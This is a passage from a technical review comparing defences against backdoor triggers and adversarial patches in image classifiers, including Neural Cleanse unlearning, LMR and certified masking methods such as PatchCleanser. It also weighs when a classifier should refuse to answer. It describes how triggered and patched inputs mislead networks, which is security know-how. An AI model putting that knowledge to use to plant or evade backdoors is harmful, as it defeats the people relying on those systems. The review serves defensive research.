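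| Trigger | Healing pictures per person | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | before repair | 91.15% | 2.73% | 99.73% |
| Square | 50 | 97.79% | 96.75% | 0.53% |
| Square | about 33 | 97.40% | 97.27% | 0.53% |
| Square | about 17 | 98.05% | 96.09% | 0.67% |
| Watermark | before repair | 93.36% | 18.62% | 81.18% |
| Watermark | 50 | 96.75% | 91.28% | 0.80% |
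| Watermark | about 33 | 96.88% | 92.32% | 0.13% |
| Watermark | about 17 | 97.27% | 91.15% | 0.13% |

Poisoned accuracy appears to include stamped pictures of the target himself. He is one of the 40 people, so poisoned accuracy would be 2.5% even if the attack were perfect.

The attack success rate is below 1% in every repaired network, but accuracy on pictures with a trigger is still lower than clean accuracy, on average by 1 percentage point for the square and 5.4 points for the watermark. With 50 healing pictures per person, the repaired network gave about 8% of the watermarked faces a wrong name other than the target's.

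Both triggers cover nearly the same share of the picture, so coverage can't explain the difference. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava attribute it to the watermark's overlap with the face, and another of their tests supports this. They put four marks in the corners of traffic signs, covering about 5.5% of the picture in total, and the repaired network read 97.91% of the marked signs correctly.

However, overlap can lower accuracy in two ways. The strokes may hide features that the network uses, or the network may misclassify faces with writing across them because it wasn't trained on any. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava say that the watermark covers key attributes and that the healing set contains no faces combined with a watermark. Only the first problem limits recovery. To separate the two, researchers could test a clean VGG-Face network on watermarked photographs, then train it on such photographs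 with the correct names and test it again. The paper includes neither test.

The figure of about 91% also comes from an easy version of the task. The healing set contains only 40 people, so the repaired network probably learns to choose among those 40. A face with its eyes partly covered is easier to match to one of 40 people than to one of 2,622. The researchers also removed mislabelled photographs and kept only frontal faces for the healing set. The experiment doesn't show whether the repaired network still recognises the other 2,582 people.

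Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava don't regard the watermark as a very realistic threat, since it would work only if nobody noticed a mark across a large part of the picture. That may be true when a guard is watching a screen, but it is less convincing for a system that automatically sorts uploaded photographs, where watermarks are common.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

Unlearning, the repair step in *Neural Cleanse*, takes a more direct approach. The defender adds a trigger to some clean pictures, keeps their true labels and trains the network to give those labels. The attacker's trigger is unknown, so the defender uses the mask $\hat m$ and pattern $\hat\delta$ from trigger inversion. If $D_1$ is the set of unchanged pictures and $D_2$ the set that receives the trigger, training minimises

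$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\ell\big(y,f(x)\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_2}\ell\big(y,f((1-\hat m)x+\hat m\hat\delta)\big).$$

The standard procedure takes 10% of the training data, adds the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, and trains the model on the whole sample once. This requires one to two orders of magnitude less computation than training a new network.

The second sum uses the reconstructed trigger, not the real one, which matters for VGG-Face because the two look very different. Training may lower the target label's score enough that the network no longer predicts it when the real trigger appears. But the real trigger also changes internal features that the reconstruction barely affects, and these changes can still lead the network to predict a label that is neither the true one nor the target. The reconstructed watermark is also much smaller than the real one, so training does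 little to teach the network to recognise a face behind the real watermark. Unlearning could therefore lower the attack success rate without restoring the true labels.

In another repair, *Neural Cleanse* switched off the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed square. With 30% of the neurons off, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of pictures, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. Because of this mismatch between the triggers, a defender who tested the repair with the reconstructed one would have thought the model was almost fully repaired.

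Unlearning did much better on the same two networks:

| VGG-Face network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | before repair | 70.8% | 99.9% |
| Square | with reconstructed trigger | 79.2% | 3.7% |
| Square | with real trigger | 79.6% | 0.0% |
| Square | clean pictures only | 79.5% | 10.91% |
| Watermark | before repair | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| Watermark | with reconstructed trigger | 78.8% | 0.0% |
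| Watermark | with real trigger | 79.6% | 0.0% |
| Watermark | clean pictures only | 79.5% | 0.0% |

The reconstructed square was more useful than clean pictures alone, though less useful than the real square. For the watermark, clean pictures were enough to bring the success rate to zero, so this experiment can't show whether the reconstruction helped. *Neural Cleanse* doesn't report poisoned accuracy for either network, so we can't tell how many watermarked faces received the right name.

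Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava compared three repairs on their 40-person dataset by measuring poisoned accuracy. The table's columns give the number of healing pictures per person.

| Repair | Square, 50 | Square, 33 | Square, 17 | Watermark, 50 | Watermark, 33 | Watermark, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFoc | 96.75% | 97.27% | 96.09% | 91.28% | 92.32% | 91.15% |
| Unlearning | 97.27% | 97.79% | 96.09% | 93.36% | 92.45% | 89.58% |
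| Clean pictures only | 92.45% | 82.68% | 82.94% | 90.10% | 92.19% | 83.72% |

Unlearning was about as good as ConFoc on both triggers. The paper's claim that unlearning leaves poisoned accuracy too low is based mainly on the traffic-sign network with the small BadNets square, where unlearning reached 65% at best and ConFoc reached between 96% and 97%.

A poor reconstruction can't have caused that failure. The published reconstructions for the traffic-sign network and the VGG-Face square didn't work as expected, so Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava used the real triggers for both. They tested unlearning with a reconstructed trigger only for the watermark, where poisoned accuracy was 93.36% with the largest healing set. A mismatch between the reconstructed and real triggers could plausibly make unlearning fail, but these experiments contain no clear example of it.

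The amount of training matters more here. On the traffic signs, retraining on clean pictures for several passes gave a poisoned accuracy of 94% to 97%, well above that from a single pass of unlearning with the real trigger. The VGG-Face attack changed only the later layers, while BadNets poisoning affects every layer, so a short repair undoes less of the BadNets backdoor.

Training on clean pictures alone does not reliably remove a backdoor. After one pass over clean pictures, the attack on the traffic-sign network in *Neural Cleanse* still worked 95.69% of the time. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning often gets stuck at weights that have a low loss on both clean and poisoned pictures. A network can label clean pictures correctly and still have its backdoor, so training on clean pictures may do little to change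 it.

The square trigger shows another weakness of using clean pictures alone. With 33 healing pictures per person, the attack success rate fell to 0.16%, but about 17% of the stamped faces received a wrong name other than the target's. That success rate was tied with the smallest set's for the lowest of the three set sizes.

### Prototype-guided defence

More recent repairs focus on the target class. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) represents each class by a prototype, an average of the internal features of its clean pictures. A trigger moves a picture's features from its own class towards the target class. In the later layers, the direction of this movement is close to that from the picture's own class prototype to the target's, so the defender can estimate the direction without any triggered pictures.

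If $P_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, $P_t$ that of the target class and $f(x)$ the features of a clean picture $x$ from class $c$, the method computes

$$V_c=P_t-P_c,\qquad L_p=\|f(x)-P_c\|^2,\qquad L_s=\cos\big(\nabla L_p,\;V_c\big).$$

It retrains the network to minimise the normal classification loss plus $\lambda L_s$, with $\lambda=10$ in the main experiments. The extra term discourages changes that would bring the image closer to the target class. The standard version gets the target label from *Neural Cleanse*, which may be a problem for large triggers. A second version avoids this by treating each class in turn as the target, and it worked nearly as well on average.

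The tests include Blended and three triggers worn on the face: real sunglasses, and a tattoo and a surgical mask that Amula and colleagues added with Snapchat filters. The tattoo and mask networks each recognise ten celebrities. A mask is solid and hides the mouth and much of the nose, so it is close to the worst case for recovery.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
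|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 93.06% | 86.11% | 92.94% | 4.87% |
| Sunglasses | 93.33% | 71.67% | 86.19% | 4.97% |
| Tattoo | 78.40% | 86.53% | 72.10% | 2.40% |
| Mask | 69.23% | 63.46% | 99.69% | 3.33% |

These are good results against the attack, although the repair for sunglasses lowers clean accuracy by more than 20 points. The results don't include poisoned accuracy, so it isn't clear how often the repaired network recognises a celebrity wearing a mask.

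Amula and colleagues rank defences by averaging the share of the original clean accuracy that each one keeps and the share of the attack success rate that it removes. A defence that left clean accuracy unchanged and gave every masked celebrity a wrong name other than the target's would score a perfect 1.

They also show heat maps in which the network's attention moves from the trigger to the rest of the subject after repair. This suggests that the network has stopped relying on the trigger, but a network can attend to a face and still misidentify it.

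### Logit-margin repulsion

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, work with the scores, or logits, that the network gives each label before it picks the highest. Their method, LMR, makes it harder for any picture outside the target class to receive the target label:

1. Train a copy of the network to get clean pictures wrong. The normal classes fade first, and the class that still receives the highest probabilities is taken as the target.
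2. Retrain the original network on clean pictures from the other classes until the target's logit is at least 3 below the highest of the others.
3. Find the features whose connections to the target class changed most in step 2, and cut them.
4. Retrain briefly in the normal way, so that the network recognises the target class again.

The first step identified the right class in every test, including those with Blended. It doesn't measure trigger size, so it avoids the weakness of *Neural Cleanse* on large triggers.

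A short calculation explains why step 2 stops the attack. Let $z_j$ be the logit of class $j$ and $c$ the target class. The margin of the target is

$$m_c(x)=z_c(x)-\max_{j\neq c}z_j(x),$$

and the network gives the target label only if this is positive. Suppose that adding the trigger can raise the margin by at most $\beta$. If every clean picture outside the target class has a margin of $-\beta$ or lower, the trigger can't make the target win. The defender can't observe $\beta$, and the value of 3 comes from experiments.

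This argument does not establish which other class the network will predict. In an invented example, a picture of a cat has logits of 8 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", the target. The trigger raises "truck" to 4 and lowers "cat" to 5, because it partly hides the animal. The attack fails because "truck" is still two points below "dog", but the network predicts "dog" instead of "cat".

The main results report clean accuracy and attack success only, although Yang and colleagues name accuracy on triggered pictures as one of their measures. The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports it for several networks:

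| Network and data | Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 92.16% | 1.06% | 89.98% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Blended | 92.20% | 0.30% | 70.70% |
| Vision transformer, 12 ImageNet classes | BadNets | 93.75% | 0.27% | 94.00% |
| Vision transformer, 12 ImageNet classes | Blended | 94.00% | 0.91% | 67.58% |
| ResNet-34, 100 Tiny-ImageNet classes | BadNets | 73.24% | 0.02% | 73.02% |
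| ResNet-34, 100 Tiny-ImageNet classes | Blended | 73.56% | 0.14% | 55.74% |

The supplement also has results for a fourth network, MobileNetV2, but its Blended figures are identical to those for VGG-16, including those from before the defence was applied. This is probably a copying error.

LMR stops both attacks almost completely. On the small BadNets patches, poisoned accuracy is within about 2 points of clean accuracy, but on Blended it is 18 to 26 points lower. On the vision transformer, nearly a third of the blended pictures get a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose.

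High coverage alone doesn't explain this, because WaNet warps the whole picture and poisoned accuracy on it was within 6 points of clean accuracy. Blended also destroys little of the object at its usual opacity of 0.2, though the supplement doesn't state the opacity in these tests. More likely, the repaired network has learned to avoid one wrong label without learning to recognise objects under the overlay. Measuring a clean network's accuracy on the same blended pictures would help to check this. If it were also about 70%, LMR would have removed the backdoor, leaving an ordinary network that handles overlays badly.

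The largest solid patch in these experiments is probably the trigger for the clean-label attack, which poisons pictures of the target class without changing their labels. Yang and colleagues enlarged it to "112" on 224×224 ImageNet pictures. If this is the side of a single square in pixels, the patch covers a quarter of the picture. LMR cut the attack success rate from 66.27% to 1.55% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.50%. But neither the main results nor the supplement reports poisoned accuracy for this trigger. The largest solid patch with both a stated size and a reported poisoned accuracy is a 6×6 square on CIFAR-10, which covers 3.5% of the picture. It triggers a backdoor that stays inactive until a user prunes the network to make it smaller. After LMR and 50% pruning, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 84.08% of clean pictures and 83.46% of triggered ones.

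### Correcting the features without retraining

It would be cheaper to leave the weights alone and remove the trigger's effect from the network's internal features as each picture passes through. If the trigger always shifts the features $h$ along one direction $u$, with length 1, the defender can subtract that part:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u .$$

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested this simplest form of projection under ideal conditions, using the features of each picture both with and without its trigger. No real defender would have these pairs. Projection worked mainly on BadNets. On a CIFAR-10 network, the attack success rate was still 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for SIG.

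Yu found that a gap between logits that involves the target's margin predicted the failures better than spatial locality or a poor match between the removed directions and the trigger's. Neither of those two explained the failures, even though all three triggers affect the whole image. The link to the margin fits with LMR's success at stopping Blended, since LMR changes that margin directly.

### Repair and cleaning on the same triggers

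No experiment described here compares a repair with a cleaning method on a large trigger. The nearest comparison sets BDFirewall beside LMR on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | BDFirewall, clean accuracy | BDFirewall, poisoned accuracy | LMR, clean accuracy | LMR, poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.13% | 84.73% | 92.16% | 89.98% |
| WaNet | 85.59% | 84.44% | 91.72% | 86.13% |
| Blended | 88.52% | 74.69% | 92.20% | 70.70% |

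The experiments used different training set-ups, and the overlays may have differed in opacity, so gaps of a few points mean little. Most of LMR's advantage on BadNets comes from its higher clean accuracy, since it doesn't alter the picture. On Blended, this advantage disappears. BDFirewall is designed to subtract the overlay, while the repaired network has to classify the picture with the overlay still there.

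Repair did better on the VGG-Face watermark, with a poisoned accuracy of about 91% for ConFoc, compared with 55% for the in-flight defence. But the two tests used different networks, people and amounts of clean data. The in-flight defence also leaves the image unaltered, so the comparison doesn't show whether repair works better than repainting.

For a solid patch over a quarter of the picture, Februus has a poisoned accuracy of about 81%, but there is no comparable figure for the repairs. Researchers could get one for large objects on the face by using the celebrity photographs that Amula and colleagues collected. The name of each masked celebrity is known, so researchers would only need to count how often the repaired network gives the right name.

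## What can be guaranteed as the covered area grows, and when should a system refuse to answer?

Februus reached 81% accuracy on large sticky notes, but this was measured for one trigger, and a different pattern or position might give a lower figure. Certified defences offer a stronger result, a proof that no pattern up to a given size can defeat the defence on a given picture. In these proofs, detection is easier than recovery because it requires a network that still works with one region hidden, rather than two.

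Researchers developed these defences against adversarial patches, not backdoor triggers. To make a patch, an attacker calculates pixel values that fool a finished network, then sticks the result on the object. The attacker doesn't interfere with training, so the network contains no planted rule. Each picture can have a different patch. The proofs cover an attacker who knows the whole defence and can place one square anywhere, filled with any pixels, but the defender must know the square's maximum size.

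### Detection with one mask

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) slide a grey square across the picture and classify the result at each position. The square is larger than any patch they expect, so at least one position hides the patch completely.

Let a mask $m$ be 1 at the visible pixels and 0 at the hidden ones. Suppose the network $f$ gives the clean picture $x$ its true label $y$ under every mask. The attacker's patch turns $x$ into $x'$, and the mask $m^*$ hides the whole patch. With this mask on, the two pictures are identical, so

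$$f(x'\odot m^*)=f(x\odot m^*)=y .$$

The attacker can't change this prediction. If another masked picture receives a different label, the system raises an alarm. If all the predictions agree, they agree on $y$, so the attacker can't make the system return a wrong answer without an alarm.

The classifier may also misread a clean picture under one or two masks, so the defence looks for agreement between neighbouring positions. For a 5×5 patch on a 28×28 picture of a digit, the mask is 7×7 and has 22×22 positions, nine of which hide the whole patch. Each 3×3 block of positions counts as a vote for a label only if its nine predictions agree. Votes for two different labels trigger the alarm. The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold on the block's average confidence.

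On CIFAR-10, a 5×5 patch covers 2.4% of the picture. With a high threshold, clean accuracy was 92.4%, but the guarantee held for only 43.8% of pictures. With a low threshold, the guarantee held for 77.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 78.8% because false alarms count as errors. McCoyd and colleagues also had to train the network on partly hidden pictures. Without this training, the defence was extremely ineffective.

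An alarm doesn't identify the true label. At least one of the conflicting predictions is right, but the attacker may control the others. In one attacked image of a digit, different blocks produced votes for 2, 3 and 6.

### Recovery with two masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, settle the disagreement with another round of masking:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
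2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, and add every possible second mask to it.
3. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, return it. If it changes, discard it.
4. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

In one illustration, a patch on a picture of a dog makes the network label it "cat" under most masks, but "dog" under one mask and "fox" under another. The mask that gives "dog" hides the patch, so adding a second mask doesn't change the label. The mask that gives "fox" leaves some of the patch visible. Adding a second mask that hides the patch changes the label, so the algorithm discards "fox".

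The guarantee holds if the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_1\odot m_2)=y\quad\text{for all masks } m_1,m_2 .$$

The algorithm then can't return a wrong label at any step. The predictions in step 1 can't all be wrong, because one mask hides the patch. A wrong label can't pass step 3, because some second mask hides the patch and restores $y$. If the majority is wrong, the prediction under the mask that hides the patch differs from it and passes step 3, so the algorithm never reaches step 4.

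The two masks may lie in the same place, so any picture that meets this condition also meets the one-mask condition for detection. The reverse isn't true, because a network may recognise a dog with its head hidden or with its body hidden, but not with both hidden.

Detection's practical advantage over recovering the label shrinks once false alarms are counted. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, which detects attacks, and PatchCleanser, which recovers the label, with the same masks on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Minority Reports could guarantee detection for up to 74.3% of pictures, but when both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each could guarantee its result for about 60%. Minority Reports must either accept false alarms on clean pictures or raise its threshold and lose guarantees, whereas PatchCleanser can resolve many disagreements on clean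 pictures and still answer.

### Conditions for a backdoored network

Neither proof mentions how the network learned its labels. They use only its predictions on masked pictures, so they also apply to a network with a backdoor, under three conditions:

- **The trigger fits under a mask.** A solid square can meet this condition. The VGG-Face watermark, Blended and WaNet can't, because they are too wide.
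- **The defender tests the suspicious network itself.** The published percentages are for ordinary networks. The defender needs clean pictures with trustworthy labels, and must check the suspicious network's predictions under the masks.
- **The masks don't activate the backdoor.** If the trigger is a grey square, a grey mask may produce the target label. The check on clean pictures would reveal this, so the defender would lose the guarantee but wouldn't receive a false one.

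If these conditions hold and the test pictures are representative, poisoned accuracy for every trigger that fits is at least the share of pictures with a recovery guarantee.

PatchCleanser can also handle a central trigger that every mask hides, because it takes its label from the masked pictures, where the trigger is gone. TrojanDec would miss such a trigger.

### The area that two masks hide

A 96×96 patch covers 9,216 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 picture, or 18%. A mask has to hide at least this much, so two masks that don't overlap hide at least 37%. The extra area is hidden because the patch's location is unknown.

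Masks that fit the patch exactly would need 129 × 129 = 16,641 positions. PatchCleanser normally uses 36 larger masks, spaced so that any patch still fits under one of them. For a patch of width $p$ on a picture of width $n$, with $k$ mask positions in each direction, the spacing $s$ and the mask width $w$ are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad w=p+s-1 .$$

With $p=96$, $n=224$ and $k=6$, the masks are 117 pixels wide. One hides 27% of the picture and two hide up to 54%.

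The table combines these calculations with PatchCleanser's results for a vision transformer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Patch | Patch coverage | Hidden by one mask | Most hidden by two masks | Recovery guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2.0% | 8.2% | 16.3% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 16.1% | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25.0% | 33.7% | 64.8% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy was still above 80% with the masks for a 112×112 patch. The guarantee is much harder to keep because the network must classify the image correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks, including those that cover most of the object. With the masks for a 192×192 patch, clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

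### PatchGuard at 96×96 pixels

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) tests a different kind of defence against a 96×96 patch. It uses BagNet-17, a network in which each local feature depends on only 17×17 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only the features near it. The network adds up the evidence for each label from all the local features.

An attacker can put a huge amount of evidence for a wrong label into the corrupted features. For each label, PatchGuard therefore finds the window of features with the most evidence and removes it before adding up the rest. The window is large enough to contain every feature that the patch can affect. PatchGuard removes either the attacker's evidence or another window with at least as much, so the wrong label ends up with no more evidence than it had outside the patch.

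Let $e_y(q)$ be the evidence for label $y$ at position $q$, $W$ the window that the patch affects, and $W^*$ the window with the most remaining evidence for the true label. PatchGuard can guarantee the true label if, for every possible $W$,

$$\sum_{q\notin W\cup W^*}e_y(q)\;\ge\;\max_{y'\ne y}\sum_{q\notin W}e_{y'}(q).$$

The true label again has to survive two losses. The attacker can erase its evidence in $W$, and the defence itself then removes $W^*$.

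On the ten-class ImageNette set, PatchGuard with masks for a 96×96 patch had 91.1% clean accuracy and could guarantee the true label for 50.7% of pictures. BagNet-17 has 26×26 feature positions on a 224×224 picture, and masking a 96×96 patch takes a 14×14 window, so two windows can remove up to 57% of the positions.

The 50.7% is a lower bound, so accuracy against a particular patch could be much higher. It also isn't directly comparable with the Februus result, which comes from traffic signs.

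At 192×192 pixels, PatchGuard falls to chance (10%). The patch leaves 27% of the picture visible, but the masking window now covers all 26×26 positions, so nothing remains after masking. This is partly due to PatchGuard's design, but Xiang and colleagues also blame the classification task itself, because even a 96×96 block can cover the whole object.

### Pictures that may already contain a patch

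PatchCleanser's recovery guarantee is established on clean test pictures whose true labels are known. A user who receives a new picture doesn't know its true label or whether it already contains a patch. So PatchCleanser may return the right label for a patched picture, but it can't certify that answer.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of certificate. To be sure of the answer, the system must show that it would return the same label for every picture that differs from the received one by a single patch, because the clean original is one of them. If the received picture already has a patch, some of these pictures have two. Hiding both takes two masks, and checking the resulting label takes two more, so MRCert uses up to four masks at once.

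They tested MRCert against PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT-CrossCert, one of a family of methods that classify partial views of a picture and combine the results. All the ImageNet results below come from clean test pictures. The last two columns give the share of pictures for which the method could also certify every patched version.

| Method | Recovery guaranteed, 16×16 | Recovery guaranteed, 32×32 | Patched versions certified, 16×16 | Patched versions certified, 32×32 |
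|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT-CrossCert | 50.9% | 41.2% | 30.5% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 63.5% | 53.4% | impossible | impossible |
| MRCert | 57.8% | 39.5% | 38.7% | 15.6% |

These patches cover only 0.5% and 2% of the picture. PatchCURE and VOT-CrossCert couldn't certify any picture against two patches of 48×48 pixels, each covering 4.6%. MRCert's condition for certifying every patched version is equivalent to PatchCURE's condition for two patches, so MRCert probably can't certify any picture against them either.

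The theory assumes that the network labels the clean original correctly. If it doesn't, the system may certify the wrong label.

Other recent work also concentrates on small patches. *CertMask* (2025), for example, tests patches covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images.

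### Guarantees from extra warnings

A detector can extend its guarantee to more pictures by warning more often. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that earlier detectors fail to certify about one in four ImageNet pictures. Their method, HiCert, can also certify pictures that the network misclassifies under some masks, if the network's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold $\tau$.

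HiCert warns if a masked picture gets a different label from the unmasked one, or gets the same label with confidence below $\tau$. The attacker can't affect the prediction under the mask that hides the patch. If that prediction is the true label, it differs from the attacker's label and causes a warning. If it's a wrong label, its low confidence causes a warning even when it matches the attacker's label. For patches covering 2% of ImageNet pictures, the gap between clean accuracy and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points with HiCert, compared with 9.1 with the earlier method ViP.

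With $\tau=1$, HiCert warns about every picture. It can't miss an attack, however large the patch, but it's useless. Recovery can't be guaranteed this way, because the system has to name the right person. A detection guarantee is therefore informative only alongside the share of pictures that the system still answers.

### When refusing costs less than answering

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a refusal costs $c$. If the system's chance of being right is $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average. It should therefore answer only if

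$$p>1-c .$$

In the earlier example, a defence gave about 54% of triggered pictures their true label. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, answering at that accuracy has an expected loss of about 0.46 per picture, so it's worthwhile only if refusing has a larger loss. If a guard can check a face by hand at a loss of 0.1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, so it should refuse here.

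A system that can estimate its chance of being right on each picture can do better. Suppose that chance is 90% on half of the pictures, because the trigger misses the face, and 18% on the rest. The average is still 54%. If a refusal counts as 0.2 of an error, answering the first half and refusing the rest gives an average penalty of 0.15 per picture, compared with 0.2 for refusing them all. But this requires reliable estimates, and a network's confidence may not be reliable when the face has been repainted.

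The defence's chance of being right on a flagged picture also depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose one picture in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 98% of triggers and flags 1% of clean pictures. About ten of every eleven flagged pictures are then clean. If the defence correctly labels 95% of the clean ones and 55% of the triggered ones, it's right on 91% of flagged pictures, which is barely enough to justify answering when $c=0.1$. However, an attacker will attack when a mistake does the most damage, so a penalty of 1 for every error may be too low.

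Certificates can help a system decide which answers to trust. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 32×32 patches, PatchCURE recovered the true label for 62.2% but couldn't certify any of those answers. MRCert recovered only 49.0% but certified 24.8%. If none of MRCert's certificates is wrong, a system that gives only its certified answers makes no mistakes but refuses about 75 of every 100 attacked pictures. A system that always gives PatchCURE's answer makes about 38 mistakes per 100. Refusing is better if a refusal does less than about half as much harm as a mistake.

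A system can also return a shortlist instead of a single label. With a patch covering 3% of each ImageNet picture, PatchGuard could guarantee the top label for 19.7% of pictures, and that the true label was among the top five for 49.6%. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) develops this idea and measures how long the list must be for patches from 16 to 112 pixels wide. A shortlist is useful when someone can check it, such as a guard comparing five names with an identity card, but not when the system must act on a single label, such as a car reading a speed limit.

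### Attackers who force refusals

In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can make a detection-only system raise an alarm every time, so it never answers. This is a serious problem for a fully driverless car, which has no person to take over. If stopping in traffic is as dangerous as misreading a sign, $c$ is close to 1 and the rule favours answering even when the system is unsure.

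The main argument for refusing to answer is that people can see a refusal, whereas a wrong label looks like any other answer. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues propose sending flagged images to a fallback procedure. Their example is a checkpoint where someone wears an adversarial sticker to pass as a law-abiding citizen. If the system raises an alarm, the guards can inspect that person more closely, so forcing a refusal works against the attacker.

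Refusing to answer is a weaker defence when the attacker only wants to cause disruption. Anyone can make a road sign unreadable by covering it completely, but a small sticker that forces a refusal takes less effort and people are less likely to notice it. Refusal is therefore most useful where someone can respond to it by removing the sticker. A car that refuses to read a speed limit sign would need another source for the limit, such as a stored map.
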